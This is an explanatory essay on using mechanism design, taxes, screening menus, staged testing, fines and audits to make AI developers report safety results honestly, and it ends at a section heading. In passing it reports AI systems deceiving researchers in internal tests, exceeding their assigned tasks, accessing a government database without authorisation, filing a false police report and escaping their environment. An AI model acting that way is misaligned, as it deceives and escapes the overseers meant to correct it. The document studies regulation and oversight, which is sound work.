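# Incentives for honest compliance by AI developers, and the limits of fines and payments

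## Why a developer might misreport, and how mechanism design studies it

Regulators of advanced AI rely on developers, the companies that train and release AI models, for information about those models. A developer runs many of the safety tests itself, keeps the records and chooses how to describe the results. It also loses money whenever a bad result delays a launch, which gives it a reason to misreport. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules for people with private information, can be used to look for rules that make honest reporting the developer's best choice. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the economist Leonid Hurwicz started the field in 1960 by describing institutions as systems for exchanging messages, and in 1972 he added the question of whether people have any reason to send true ones. By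 the early 1980s economists were using the theory to study monopolies whose production costs the regulator could not observe. Some researchers now apply it to AI companies, studying instruments such as taxes, fines, licences, prizes and rewards for disclosure.

### What developers report, and what a regulator can check

In September 2026, OpenAI had to decide whether to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. In internal tests, the model tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The company then confirmed that it would not release the model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI gave up the launch, so this is not a case of misreporting. But the results came from the company's own tests.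 A developer with the same results and a rival about to release could have described the results more mildly and kept its October date, and a regulator would have had little evidence to dispute its account.

Current law relies heavily on what developers report about themselves. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow safety frameworks (documents that set out how they assess and reduce risk). Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that because companies hold much of the technical expertise, the law leaves them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. Some kinds of report can be verified much more fully than others.

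Anyone can compare a developer's framework with what the developer publishes later. In its framework of May 2026, OpenAI promised to give every new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, looked for those tiers in the documents for three later releases, found none, and alleged that OpenAI had broken the law. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). An outsider can spot a missing tier this way, but needs access to the model or the test records to judge whether a published tier is right.

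Evaluation results are harder to check. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* that AI companies typically keep their datasets, model weights and training procedures private, so a regulator may see only a model's outputs on a finite set of test cases. A model that fails on one sample may pass on another. Rerunning a published test also cannot reveal other tests that the developer ran but did not report.

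Whether a developer can hide an incident depends largely on whether it reaches anyone outside the company. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a suit that four organisations brought against five AI companies, alleges that AI agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Incidents like these have outside witnesses. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI discovered a July escape by hundreds of its agents only days afterwards. If true, this means a developer can fail to report an incident because it does not yet know about it. Some incidents also fall outside the law. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack.

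### Hidden information and hidden action

A regulator does not know everything the developer knows about the model's risk, and it cannot see how much safety work the developer did. Economists call the first problem hidden information and the second hidden action. Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), gives the standard names for the resulting incentive problems. Adverse selection is the problem of getting people to share information honestly, and moral hazard is the problem of getting them to make efforts that others cannot monitor.

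A developer that wants to look compliant can exploit both. Suppose it writes, "We tested this model thoroughly and judge its risk to be low." The judgement about risk may conceal a bad result, and the claim about testing may conceal that little testing took place. In the second case the developer need not lie about risk, because a company that barely looks for dangers can truthfully report that it found none. It may also pay for evidence that looks better without making the model safer, a practice called falsification. In a lawsuit, California's attorney general has accused OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

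The double problem is older than AI. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2014* (2014) describes how the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole studied a regulator that did not fully know a monopoly's costs or its choice of production techniques. Fryer's *The Economics of Regulating AI* places AI developers in much the same position as the monopoly, because the regulator often cannot observe their true costs, motives or daily behaviour, and the developers know this and act strategically.

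### The basic terms in a worked example

In mechanism design, a developer's *type* is the information it has that the regulator lacks. A *mechanism* is a rule that turns reports and evidence into decisions and payments. It is *incentive-compatible* if honest reporting is each developer's best choice. It meets the *participation constraint* if an honest developer does at least as well by taking part as by staying out.

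In this example, which uses invented figures in millions of dollars, a developer's model is either low-risk or high-risk. If the developer reports low risk, the regulator lets it release the model immediately for a charge *c*. If it reports high risk, it must make repairs first. An immediate release earns 100, but a high-risk developer expects to lose 20 of that to lawsuits and departing customers. Repairs cost 25 and the delay costs another 5, but the repairs eliminate the expected loss. Staying outside the scheme, perhaps by selling only in other countries, is worth 50.

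| Developer's type | Reports low risk, releases at once | Reports high risk, repairs, releases later | Stays outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 100 − *c* | 70 | 50 |
| High risk | 80 − *c* | 70 | 50 |

With no charge, the high-risk developer earns 80 by misreporting and 70 by reporting honestly, so it misreports. Honesty is at least as good as misreporting for the low-risk developer if 100 − *c* ≥ 70, and for the high-risk developer if 70 ≥ 80 − *c*. Any charge between 10 and 30 satisfies both conditions. At *c* = 20, honest reporting earns the low-risk developer 80 and the high-risk developer 70. Both payoffs exceed the outside option of 50, so the participation constraint also holds. If the outside option were worth 75, the high-risk developer would leave, and the regulator would get no report on the model it most needed to know about.

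The scheme works because the two types value an early release differently. The high-risk developer expects to bear a loss of 20 itself, which is why the range of workable charges is 20 wide. Without that loss, both types would earn 100 − *c* from immediate release, and the only workable charge would be 30, at which each type earns the same whatever it reports.

Now suppose the regulator cannot see whether the repairs happened. The high-risk developer then reports honestly, waits out the delay and skips the repairs, which earns it 100 − 5 − 20 = 75 instead of 70. The low-risk developer now claims to be high-risk and skips the repairs, which earns it 95 instead of the 80 it gets from honesty at a charge of 20. Because hidden actions can give developers a reason to misreport, Myerson's definition of incentive compatibility covers obedience as well as honesty: people must do best by telling the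 truth and then following the plan.

In pollution control, companies that claim high costs for cutting emissions must accept a low level of activity, or every company will make the same claim, according to the Nobel Prize's *The Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences in Memory of Alfred Nobel* (2007). The repairs in the example discouraged false claims in the same way. Once a developer could skip them, claiming to be high-risk cost it 5 instead of 30.

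### The revelation principle

Real schemes are more complicated than this one. They can involve questionnaires, negotiations and appeals, and developers may distort the truth at every stage. Because of the revelation principle, an analyst does not have to study each arrangement separately.

In a *direct* mechanism, each developer reports only its type. An *equilibrium* is a pattern of behaviour in which nobody gains by changing only their own part. By the revelation principle, for any equilibrium of any mechanism there is a direct mechanism in which honest reporting is an equilibrium and every type gets the same outcome as before. To construct it from a mechanism in which type *t* sends the message *m*(*t*), let a report of *t* have the same effect as *m*(*t*) had in the original. If type *t* could gain by reporting *t′* instead, it could have gained by sending *m*(*t′*) in the original mechanism,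 which is impossible because *m*(*t*) was already its best message.

Suppose developers score their own risk out of ten, and each reports two points below its true score because a bigger lie would risk a fine. If the regulator orders an outside review for reported scores of 5 or more, it reviews models with a true score of 7 or more. The regulator could instead ask for true scores and order reviews from 7. A developer with a true score of 7 could then report 6 to avoid review, but the regulator would treat that as it used to treat a reported 4 from the same developer, with the same risk of a fine. The developer had already decided that reporting 4 was not worth that risk.

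To find out whether any scheme can reach a goal, an analyst therefore needs to examine only the honest schemes, which reduce to inequalities like the pair above. If no honest scheme reaches the goal, no scheme that asks developers different questions will either.

Getting people to report honestly can mean giving up some beneficial trades, though. Myerson describes a seller who values an object at $0 or $80 and a buyer who values it at $100 or $20, with each value equally likely and known only to its holder. If a mediator sets the price halfway between the reported values, the $0 seller can expect a profit of $30 from honesty and $45 from claiming to value the object at $80. Among plans that treat both sides alike, even the honest plan with the most trade misses a sale that would have benefited both one time in twelve. A regulator should expect similar losses, such as when it holds back a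 safe model because releasing it freely would tempt developers of risky models to claim that theirs are safe too.

The principle also leaves some practical problems open. Honesty is one equilibrium of the direct scheme, but the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that there may be others with worse results. The proof also assumes that the regulator keeps to its rule after hearing the reports. If an honest report this year brings stricter demands next year, developers will hold back from the start, which economists call the ratchet effect.

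### Statements and evidence

The proof assumes that any type can send any message. This holds for an unverifiable statement such as "we judge the risk to be low", which a reckless developer can write as easily as a careful one, but not for hard evidence, which only some types can produce. In *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, Strausz (2017) compares a person with $10 in his pocket to one with $20. Both can claim to have $20, but only the second can put it on the table. For an AI developer, hard evidence might be a test that an outsider can rerun on the released model, or original logs that nobody could have altered.

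Evidence helps the regulator, but it can make the revelation principle fail. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, showed when the principle still holds. Strausz reproduces their counterexample, which is easy to adapt to developers. Suppose a model is high-, medium- or low-risk, and every developer prefers to release immediately. A high-risk developer can assemble test results typical of a high-risk or a medium-risk model. A medium-risk developer can assemble medium-risk or low-risk results, and a low-risk developer only low-risk ones. The regulator wants to delay only the high-risk model.

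The regulator can release the medium-risk developer's model and block the high-risk developer's by releasing only models with low-risk results. The medium-risk developer can exaggerate its safety enough to show such results, but the high-risk developer cannot. If the scheme relied on honest results, the regulator would have to release models with medium-risk results, which the high-risk developer can also show. A scheme that tolerates a predictable exaggeration can therefore separate the two developers, while no scheme of honest results can.

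The trouble arises because high can pass for medium and medium for low, but high cannot pass for low. In the setting of *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2021), the revelation principle holds exactly when there are no such gaps. Where it fails, finding the best mechanism is NP-hard even with only two possible outcomes, meaning that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies AI systems, not companies, and assumes that a system can hide an ability but cannot fake one. That assumption rules out such gaps, and a version of the principle holds.

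Strausz fixes this by separating the claim from the evidence. The developer first states its type, and the rule then specifies the outcome and the evidence the developer must provide. For example, a developer that says "medium" may release its model if it produces low-risk results. The regulator knows that these results flatter the model, but the claims are now honest because a high-risk developer cannot produce such results and so gains nothing by saying "medium". *Screening for breakthroughs* (2020) uses a related principle, in which the report also comes before the evidence. Its key requirement is that each type has one most informative way to disclose. A developer that can hand over its whole test archive probably meets this requirement, but one that can only choose among partial summaries may not.

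### Payment-based regulation

*Payment-based regulation* is any scheme that works only by paying or charging money. Examples include fines, prizes, subsidies and Pigouvian taxes, where a Pigouvian tax equals the harm that an activity does to others. Quotas, compulsory repairs and the power to refuse a licence are not payment-based. The worked example was a mixed scheme because the regulator charged for early release but also ordered repairs.

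If the regulator gives no order, developers can release whenever they like, and the charge depends only on what a developer reports, then every type of developer will make whichever report carries the lowest charge. A regulator that can use only money must therefore tie the payment to something besides the report, such as the decision to release, a test result, audit findings or the harm that follows.

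## Menus, taxes and private beliefs about risk

A regulator that never checks developers' reports can still attach a decision and a payment to each possible report and let developers choose among these packages. Safe and risky developers will choose differently only if they value some part of the packages differently.

### Why identical preferences produce identical reports

Suppose a report *r* leads to a decision *d*(*r*), such as immediate release or a six-month delay, and a payment *p*(*r*). Each developer sends the report whose decision and payment together benefit it most. If the safe developer values every combination of decision and payment as the risky one does, the same report is best for both, and both send it. Two reports can tie for best, as they did in the earlier example when neither type expected lawsuits and the charge was exactly 30. The types might then report differently,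 but neither has a reason to, and even a tiny change in the charge would lead both to send the same report.

The revelation principle implies that longer questionnaires and extra rounds of negotiation do not help. *Direct Implementation with Evidence* (2021) states the general limit that every mechanism produces the same outcome in two situations if people's preferences and evidence are the same in both.

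The limit matters for AI because much of the harm falls on outsiders. A company whose model might help strangers commit fraud earns the same subscription revenue whether the risk is 1% or 10%. If the company bears none of the harm, its knowledge of the risk doesn't affect what it wants. A charge for accidents changes this because a risky developer expects to pay it more often than a safe one, whereas both dislike a flat registration fee equally.

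### Screening menus

A screening menu is a list of packages designed so that different types pick different ones. Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, worked out the best policy for a regulator who does not know a monopoly's costs. The regulator sets the price and subsidy according to the costs the firm reports. Such a policy can separate low-cost firms from high-cost ones because an extra sale is worth more to a low-cost firm.

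Accident risk can play the same part for AI developers. In this invented example, an accident would cost the public $1 billion. The chance of an accident is 1% for a safe developer's model and 10% for a risky developer's. On the fast track, a developer releases its model at once and pays for any accident in full. On the slow track, it spends $40 million on supervised tests and repairs that remove the danger.

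| Developer | Expected cost, fast track | Cost, slow track | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, believes its risk is 1% | 10 | 40 | Fast |
| Risky, believes its risk is 10% | 100 | 40 | Slow |
| Risky, believes its risk is 2% | 20 | 40 | Fast |

The menu sorts the first two developers correctly, and it would do so at any slow-track cost between 10 and 100. The same reasoning covers any pair of packages that combine a fee with a share of the liability. Let the accident probabilities be *a* for the safe type and *b* for the risky type, with *b* larger, and let the harm be *H*. The safe type's package has liability share *s* and fee *f*, and the risky type's has *s′* and *f′*. Each type prefers its own package if

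*asH* + *f* ≤ *as′H* + *f′* and *bs′H* + *f′* ≤ *bsH* + *f*.

Adding the two inequalities cancels the fees and leaves (*b* − *a*)(*s* − *s′*)*H* ≥ 0. So *s* must be at least as large as *s′*, which means a menu of this kind can separate the types only by giving the safe developer more of the liability. Car insurance works similarly when drivers who expect few accidents accept a larger deductible for a lower premium.

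The menu fails in the third row of the table. A risky developer that believes its risk is 2% expects to pay 20 on the fast track, so it skips the repairs. The true expected damage is still 100, and repairs costing 40 would have prevented it. The developer will have to pay if the accident happens, but it underestimates the risk too much for that to deter it. It also chose its track honestly, based on what it believed about its risk.

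A regulator who knew about this overconfidence could subsidise the slow track until it cost the developer between 10 and 20. But no subsidy would separate the two developers if the risky one put its risk at 0.5%. The risky developer would then expect to pay only 5 on the fast track, and any slow track cheap enough to attract it would also attract the safe developer. The menu sorts developers by what they believe about their risk, so it helps the regulator only if the more dangerous developers also believe their risk is higher.

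Differences between types do not guarantee a useful menu, even when everyone's beliefs are accurate. *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Demand* (1988) covers a firm that knows more about demand than its regulator does. If the cost of each extra unit rises with output, the regulator can get the firm to use its knowledge entirely in the public interest. If that cost falls with output, the regulator gains nothing from the firm's knowledge and sets the same price regardless of demand.

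### Fryer's regulatory tracks

In March 2026 the economist Roland Fryer proposed in the *Wall Street Journal* that regulators offer AI companies a choice of regulatory tracks. He complains, among other things, that existing rules drive out useful products. He says he is working with companies that abandoned hiring algorithms because of legal exposure, even though the algorithms had produced more meritocratic results than human judgement alone.

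One menu of this kind has an open track and a closed track. A developer on the open track faces lighter rules but gives a certified auditor full access. A developer on the closed track keeps its secrets but pays for all the harm it causes. The menu is meant to draw safe developers, which have little to hide, to the open track and risky ones to the closed track.

This sorting reverses the one in the earlier example, where the safe developer chose liability. With the same accident figures, the closed track costs the safe developer an expected 10 and the risky developer an expected 100. If the open track costs each of them 5 in paperwork, both will choose it unless a credible audit deters the risky one. To deter it, the expected loss from the audit must exceed 95. If the auditor would find the danger half the time, exposure must therefore cost the developer more than 190.

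Relying on an audit has one advantage over relying on liability alone. A risky developer that wrongly thinks itself safe will choose the open track, where the auditor may discover the mistake, whereas no one would have checked for it on the fast track in the earlier example.

Regulators can also combine audits with menus. *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing*, a 1984 article, models a regulator who does not know a firm's costs. The firm gains from overstating them because the regulator then lets it charge more. In the model, the best policy is to audit the firm when it reports that its costs will be high, and to order a refund to consumers if the audit finds lower costs than the report implied. An AI developer would more often gain from understating its risk, so the corresponding policy would direct audits at claims of low risk.

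### Taxes when developers are more optimistic than the regulator

The liability on the fast track is a Pigouvian tax on realised harm, which the developer pays only after an accident. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) examines how such taxes work when a developer and its regulator disagree about the danger.

Their model has one developer, many identical households and two periods. In the first period the developer decides how many households may use its AI system. Use harms other people in proportion to the number of users, but nobody knows how large the harm per user is. A limited release may reveal this, and a larger one is more likely to. In the second period everyone sees what the release revealed, and the developer expands or withdraws the system. As the only seller, it charges users the full amount that the system is worth to them.

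Without regulation, the developer considers only the harm it would suffer itself. If it expects enough of that harm, it will choose a limited release on its own. Guerreiro and colleagues point to Anthropic's Project Glasswing of April 2026, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model meant to provide information about risks before wider deployment. A developer that expects to suffer little harm will release to everyone immediately.

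An example with invented figures shows how the taxes work. There are a million households, and the system is worth $100 to each of them in each of two periods, which count equally. It causes others either no harm or $300 of harm per user. The regulator thinks the two cases are equally likely and so expects $150 of harm per user. The developer puts the chance of harm at 20% and so expects $60. The developer suffers none of the harm.

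If the developer shared the regulator's estimate, a tax on realised harm would lead it to make the choices society would want in both periods, including how many people to include in a first, limited release. Its profit would match society's net benefit because it would collect the whole value through the price and pay for the whole harm through the tax. For each user, it would expect to collect $100 and pay $150, and its $50 loss would equal the expected loss to society.

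The developer expects to pay only $60 per user under its actual estimate and keep $40, so it releases to everyone in the first period. The regulator could raise the developer's expected payment to $150 by multiplying the tax by 2.5, but it must know what the developer believes to choose that multiple. No multiple would deter a developer that is certain its system is harmless, because that developer expects to pay nothing however high the tax is.

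The regulator can instead tax expected harm in advance, using its own estimate. With a tax of $150 per user in the first period, even the optimistic developer loses money on each sale and will not release the system widely just for the revenue. In the second period, the regulator sets the tax according to what the first release revealed. The developer expands the release if the system proved harmless, and withdraws the system if it proved harmful or if the first release revealed nothing.

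The remaining difficulty is the size of the test. Suppose a test on a share *x* of households reveals whether the system is harmless with probability √*x*, so a test on a quarter of them succeeds half the time. Learning that the system is harmless makes it possible to earn $100 per household in the second period. The regulator thinks a successful test has a 50% chance of showing that the system is harmless, so it values a successful test at $50 per household. The developer thinks the chance is 80%, so it values one at $80. The regulator estimates that testing on a share *x* does $50*x* of harm per household in the population, and the developer bears the same cost once it has paid the tax.

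The regulator therefore wants the *x* that maximises 50√*x* − 50*x*, which is 25%. The developer maximises 80√*x* − 50*x* and chooses 64%. It tests too widely because it is optimistic that the results will allow a profitable launch.

An additional first-period tax of 30√*x* dollars per household would cancel the difference and bring the developer back to 25%. But the coefficient of 30 depends on the gap between the two beliefs, so the regulator has to ask the developer what it believes. A developer that reported its belief honestly would expect to make $12.5 million over the two periods. If it claimed to share the regulator's more pessimistic belief, it would escape the additional tax, test on 64% of households and expect to make $32 million. Guerreiro and colleagues show that taxes corrected for beliefs reach the best outcome if the regulator can observe those beliefs, and that developers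 will feign pessimism if it cannot.

A single tax rate on each test user cannot solve the problem for developers with different beliefs:

| First-period rule | Test size if the developer shares the regulator's belief | Test size if it is optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Tax of $150 per user | 25% | 64% |
| Tax of $180 per user | about 10% | 25% |
| Limit of 25% of households, no tax | 25% | 25% |

A rate of $180 corrects the optimist, but at that rate a developer who shares the regulator's belief tests far too little. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, the best single rate balances these errors across the developers the regulator might face, but most of them generally still choose the wrong test size.

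### Limited testing, then approval or withdrawal

The last row of the table shows the first stage of the policy that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend. If the regulator's estimate of harm is low enough, the regulator allows a full release immediately. Otherwise it limits the first release to the test size it considers best. In the second stage, it looks at the results and either approves general release or orders the developer to withdraw the system.

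In their model this policy reaches the social optimum without the regulator having to ask what developers believe. Every developer is at least as optimistic as the regulator, so each one tests up to the limit, however much further it would have gone otherwise. The regulator also does not have to commit in advance, because it chooses the best second-stage decision after seeing the results.

The policy avoids the no-separation argument because the regulator wants the same test from every developer, whatever that developer believes. The test then supplies the evidence that developers' reports could not. Guerreiro and colleagues stress that the test produces information neither side had at the start, rather than sorting developers into types.

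Some regulators already use staged testing. Guerreiro and colleagues note that the British Financial Conduct Authority introduced a "sandbox" in 2015, where firms try out products on a limited number of customers, and that more than 50 financial regulators have followed. The EU's AI Act also provides for sandboxes. In the United States, more than 60 allies of President Trump urged him in May 2026 to adopt testing and approval before release, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026). Trump then postponed signing an executive order on AI oversight. The commentary argued that such approval focuses on the wrong target.

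### What the result depends on

Guerreiro and colleagues compare approval with *linear* taxes, which charge the same amount for every user. They acknowledge that a tax with a sudden jump could do as well as approval. In the example, the regulator could charge nothing for a test on exactly 25% of households. For a test of any other size, it would take all the revenue, plus enough to cancel what the developer hoped to gain from the information. After the test, it would take all revenue from any release other than the efficient one. These charges alone would make every developer comply. The result therefore shows only that a constant rate per user is too blunt for the first period, not that payment-based regulation must fail.

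Even a linear tax is enough to produce the right second-period decision in their model. Once the test results are in, the regulator sets the tax at zero to allow the system's release or at the full price to force its withdrawal. A tax at the full price works as a ban because developers gain nothing from selling. Unlike the tax, approval also lets the regulator control the size of the test.

The best way to regulate a monopoly depends on which tools the regulator may use. *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs* (2022) finds that a simple price cap can be the best policy when the regulator cannot pay or charge the firm, but not in Baron and Myerson's model, where the regulator can.

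A more serious assumption is that the regulator's beliefs are right. Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare by society's beliefs, which the regulator shares, and treat the developer's optimism as a mistake. Suppose that in the example the developer faces a tax on realised harm and releases to everyone at once. If the regulator's 50% is correct, staged testing does better than this by an expected $12.5 million over the two periods. If the developer's 20% is correct, staged testing does worse by $70 million, because it delays a system that was probably harmless and may never show that it was. If the release were irreversible, there would be no second period in which to use what was learned in the first, and the regulator would block the system. That would save an expected $50 million if the regulator is right and give up $40 million if the developer is.

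The developer might also know of a danger that the regulator has missed. Suppose the regulator expects $50 of harm per user and allows immediate release, while the developer has private test results that point to $300. The staged policy contains no charge for harm, so the developer releases its system and society loses $200 per user. A tax on realised harm would have prevented the release. The model excludes this case by assuming that no developer is more pessimistic than the regulator, but it may be the most important case for a regulator worried about concealment.

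A regulator can combine a tax on realised harm with testing and approval. In the example, the tax would deter a developer with frightening private results, and the limit on test users would restrain an overconfident one. Guerreiro and colleagues say that taxes on realised harm perform well when developers know much more than the regulator and the two sides disagree little. Testing and approval become more attractive when disagreement is large and private, when harm is hard to trace to a particular model, or when developers could not pay for the damage.

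Staged testing needs trustworthy results too. In the model, a successful test produces a public signal that the developer cannot manipulate. Harm is also assumed to be proportional to the number of users, so a small test carries only a small risk. That assumption is plausible for harms such as misinformation. It is much less plausible for an AI agent that escapes its test environment, or for a system that one malicious tester could use to build a weapon, because limiting the number of testers would do little to contain either.

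### Prices, quantities and shared beliefs

The choice between taxing users and limiting their number is an example of an older problem in economics. In *Prices vs. Quantities*, Weitzman (1974) asked whether a regulator should set a price and let firms decide how much to produce, or set the quantity directly. If the regulator knew everything, the two would be equivalent, because it could get any quantity by setting the right price. They differ when the regulator is unsure of the firm's costs.

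Under a price, the firm responds to its actual costs, which is useful, but the quantity then varies in ways that the regulator did not plan. Under an order the quantity is certain, even if it turns out to be needlessly expensive. Weitzman measured the advantage of prices, for small uncertainties, as

Δ = σ²(*C″* + *B″*) / 2(*C″*)².

Here σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. *C″* is the rate at which marginal cost rises with output, and *B″*, a negative number, is the rate at which the benefit of one more unit changes with output. Δ is the advantage of prices over quantities, so prices are better when it is positive. If σ² is 100, *C″* is 2 and *B″* is −1, Δ is 12.5. If *B″* is −6 instead, Δ is −50 and quantities are better, because the benefit of one more unit falls so sharply that the harm from unplanned variation in output outweighs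 the value of the firm's flexibility.

Weitzman's example of a sharply curved benefit is a river where pollution is right at the level that makes it unfit for swimming. If a policy lets pollution go even slightly above that level, most of the benefit it was meant to protect is lost. If AI has similar thresholds, such as the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon, that is a reason to prefer direct limits. A tax is more attractive if the harm rises steadily with use.

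Prices also do badly when marginal cost is nearly flat, because a small mistake in the price then produces a huge change in quantity. This happens in the second period of Guerreiro and colleagues' model. Each additional user of the system in the example is worth the same $100, so everyone uses it at a tax of $99 and no one does at $101. But they attribute the failure of taxes in their model to the regulator's uncertainty about the firm's opinion of the harm to others, an opinion the regulator considers wrong. In Weitzman's model, the regulator is instead uncertain about the firm's costs, and a price is useful because the firm knows them better.

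Weitzman noted that prices work less well when output is hard to measure continuously but compliance is easy to check on a pass-or-fail basis. Nobody can easily record how much pollutant seeps into the ground from an open-pit mine, for example, but an inspector can see whether the operator has installed a given technology. A regulator could find it easier to check that an AI developer stayed within a limit on test users than to add up the harm its model did across society. Weitzman also found that prices work better when many producers have unrelated costs, since a single price shifts production to whichever can produce most cheaply. The most advanced AI models come from a few companies using broadly similar methods, which weakens that argument for prices.

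Weitzman observed that producers have an incentive to distort what they tell the planner, whether the planner regulates by price or by quantity, because their information is used to set the price or the target.

Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, reaches a conclusion much more favourable to taxes. In his model, researchers and firms choose between two technologies, either of which may prove harmful, and people learn about the harm by using them. A tax equal to the expected harm, given what everyone has learned so far, leads to the best use of both technologies. It also directs researchers to the right one, under an assumption about how research effort turns into success. The regulator can calculate this tax without asking anyone, because everybody starts with the same estimate of the danger and revises it using the same evidence. Guerreiro and colleagues get a different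 answer because the developers in their model hold private beliefs that differ from the regulator's.

Gans then adds two practical restrictions. Regulators can act only against a technology that has already proved harmful, and nobody can pay more than the gains from using it. Under these conditions, liability for realised harm does at least as well as a tax, and a tax does at least as well as a ban on adoption. Liability can do better than a tax because the prospect of paying damages makes firms consider possible harm from both the technology known to be harmful and its untested rival, while a tax on the first doesn't account for harm from the second. This argument depends on firms estimating the danger correctly. An overconfident firm would discount possible damages, just as the risky developer did on the fast track.

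The case against bans also depends on the size of the harm. Suppose the basic version of a technology is worth 10, an improved version is worth 20, and either version does harm of 15. The basic version is not worth using, but the improved one is, and a ban would prevent people from using it. A tax of 15 would keep the basic version off the market but allow the improved one. If the harm were 25, neither version would be worth using, and Gans concludes that harm this large strengthens the case for prohibition.

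## Fines backed by random audits

A regulator can audit a developer by comparing its report with its test logs and models, and fine the developer if the report doesn't match them. Audits cost money, so the regulator will probably check only some reports. Auditors also make mistakes. Whether honesty is more profitable than misreporting depends on the size of the fine and on how much more often the regulator fines developers that misreport than it fines honest ones.

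### The floor and the ceiling

Let *V* be the value of access to the market and *C* the cost of complying with the rules. Misreporting brings an extra gain *G*, which includes any compliance costs the developer saves. The detection rate is *p*, the false-positive rate is *f* and the fine is *F*. A developer that cares only about its average profit compares three options:

| Choice | Expected profit |
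|---|---|
| Join and report honestly | *V* − *C* − *fF* |
| Join and misreport | *V* − *C* + *G* − *pF* |
| Stay out | 0 |

Honesty does at least as well as misreporting if (*p* − *f*)*F* ≥ *G*. The detection rate alone is not what deters, because an honest developer also expects to pay some fines. Honesty does at least as well as staying out if *fF* ≤ *V* − *C*, which is the participation constraint. The fine therefore has a floor and a ceiling:

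*G* / (*p* − *f*) ≤ *F* ≤ (*V* − *C*) / *f*.

In an invented example, *G* is $60 million, *V* is $100 million, *C* is $20 million and the false-positive rate is 5%. The ceiling is then $80 million / 0.05 = $1.6 billion, and the floor depends on the detection rate.

| Detection rate | Floor | Ceiling | Mistaken fines an honest developer expects to pay at the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 240 | 1,600 | 12 |
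| 10% | 1,200 | 1,600 | 60 |
| 8% | 2,000 | 1,600 | 100 |

At a detection rate of 8%, no fine can deter misreporting and also keep honest developers in the market. A fine large enough to deter misreporting would cost an honest developer 100 on average, and the market is worth only 80 to it after compliance costs. A fine slightly too high for honest developers to join would leave only dishonest ones in the market. At 1,700, for example, an honest developer expects to lose 5 by joining, while one that misreports expects to make 4.

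The floor lies below the ceiling only if *p*/*f* is at least 1 + *G*/(*V* − *C*), which is 1.75 here. Auditing more often does not change *p*/*f*. The first row of the table assumes that the regulator audits half of all developers, and that an audit exposes 60% of misreports but also wrongly condemns 10% of honest reports. If the regulator audits only a quarter of developers, the detection rate falls to 15% and the false-positive rate to 2.5%. The floor and the ceiling both double, to 480 and 3,200, so the gap between them remains wide. In the last row, the audits are too inaccurate. Half of developers are audited and the detection rate is 8%, so an audit exposes only 16% of misreports while condemning 10% of honest reports. That puts *p*/*f* at 1.6, and doubling the number of audits would not raise it, because wrongful findings would double along with detections.

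If auditors fine honest and dishonest developers equally often, the left side of the deterrence condition is zero and no fine is large enough to deter dishonesty. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) proves a version of this for insurance contracts in which a company declares which AI model it is using. If a false declaration is profitable and the insurer has no chance of detecting it, no finite penalty makes honesty the best choice. The insurer can improve its checks, stop accepting that declaration, or tolerate some lying.

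Random audits may not catch a developer that runs a safety test ten times, reports the best result and keeps no record of the others. If they can't, multiplying the fine by a hundred would not deter it. A regulator could instead refuse to count any test that the developer had not registered before running it, so the developer would gain nothing by reporting an unregistered result.

### Rare audits and large fines

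If a fine can be as large as the regulator likes, audits can be very rare. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) adds up society's losses from offences, including the harm they do and the expense of catching and punishing offenders. Police and courts use resources, but society loses almost nothing from a fine beyond the expense of collecting it, because the money goes from the offender to someone else.

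Suppose offenders care only about the average penalty. If the government halves the chance of conviction and doubles the fine, the number of offences stays the same and the government spends less on enforcement. It can then do the same again. Becker concluded that in this case the government should lower the chance of conviction almost to zero and raise the fine to match.

The argument still holds when audits produce false positives, at least for developers that care only about average outcomes. With a detection rate of 30% and a fine of 240, an honest developer expects to pay 12 in mistaken fines. With half as many audits and a fine of 480, it still expects to pay 12, and misreporting is just as unattractive. But a risk-averse developer would mind a small chance of a ruinous mistaken fine more than a larger chance of a modest one, so rare, enormous fines would frighten off honest developers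 as well as dishonest ones.

Becker also gave reasons not to raise fines and lower the chance of detection as far as possible. Some offenders like risk, and they respond more to an increase in the chance of conviction than to an equal percentage increase in the punishment. Estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States suggested that criminals generally liked risk. Judges and juries may also refuse to convict when the punishment seems too harsh, so raising the fine can lower the chance of conviction. And a company cannot pay more than it has, even if the law allows a larger fine.

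### Which reports to audit

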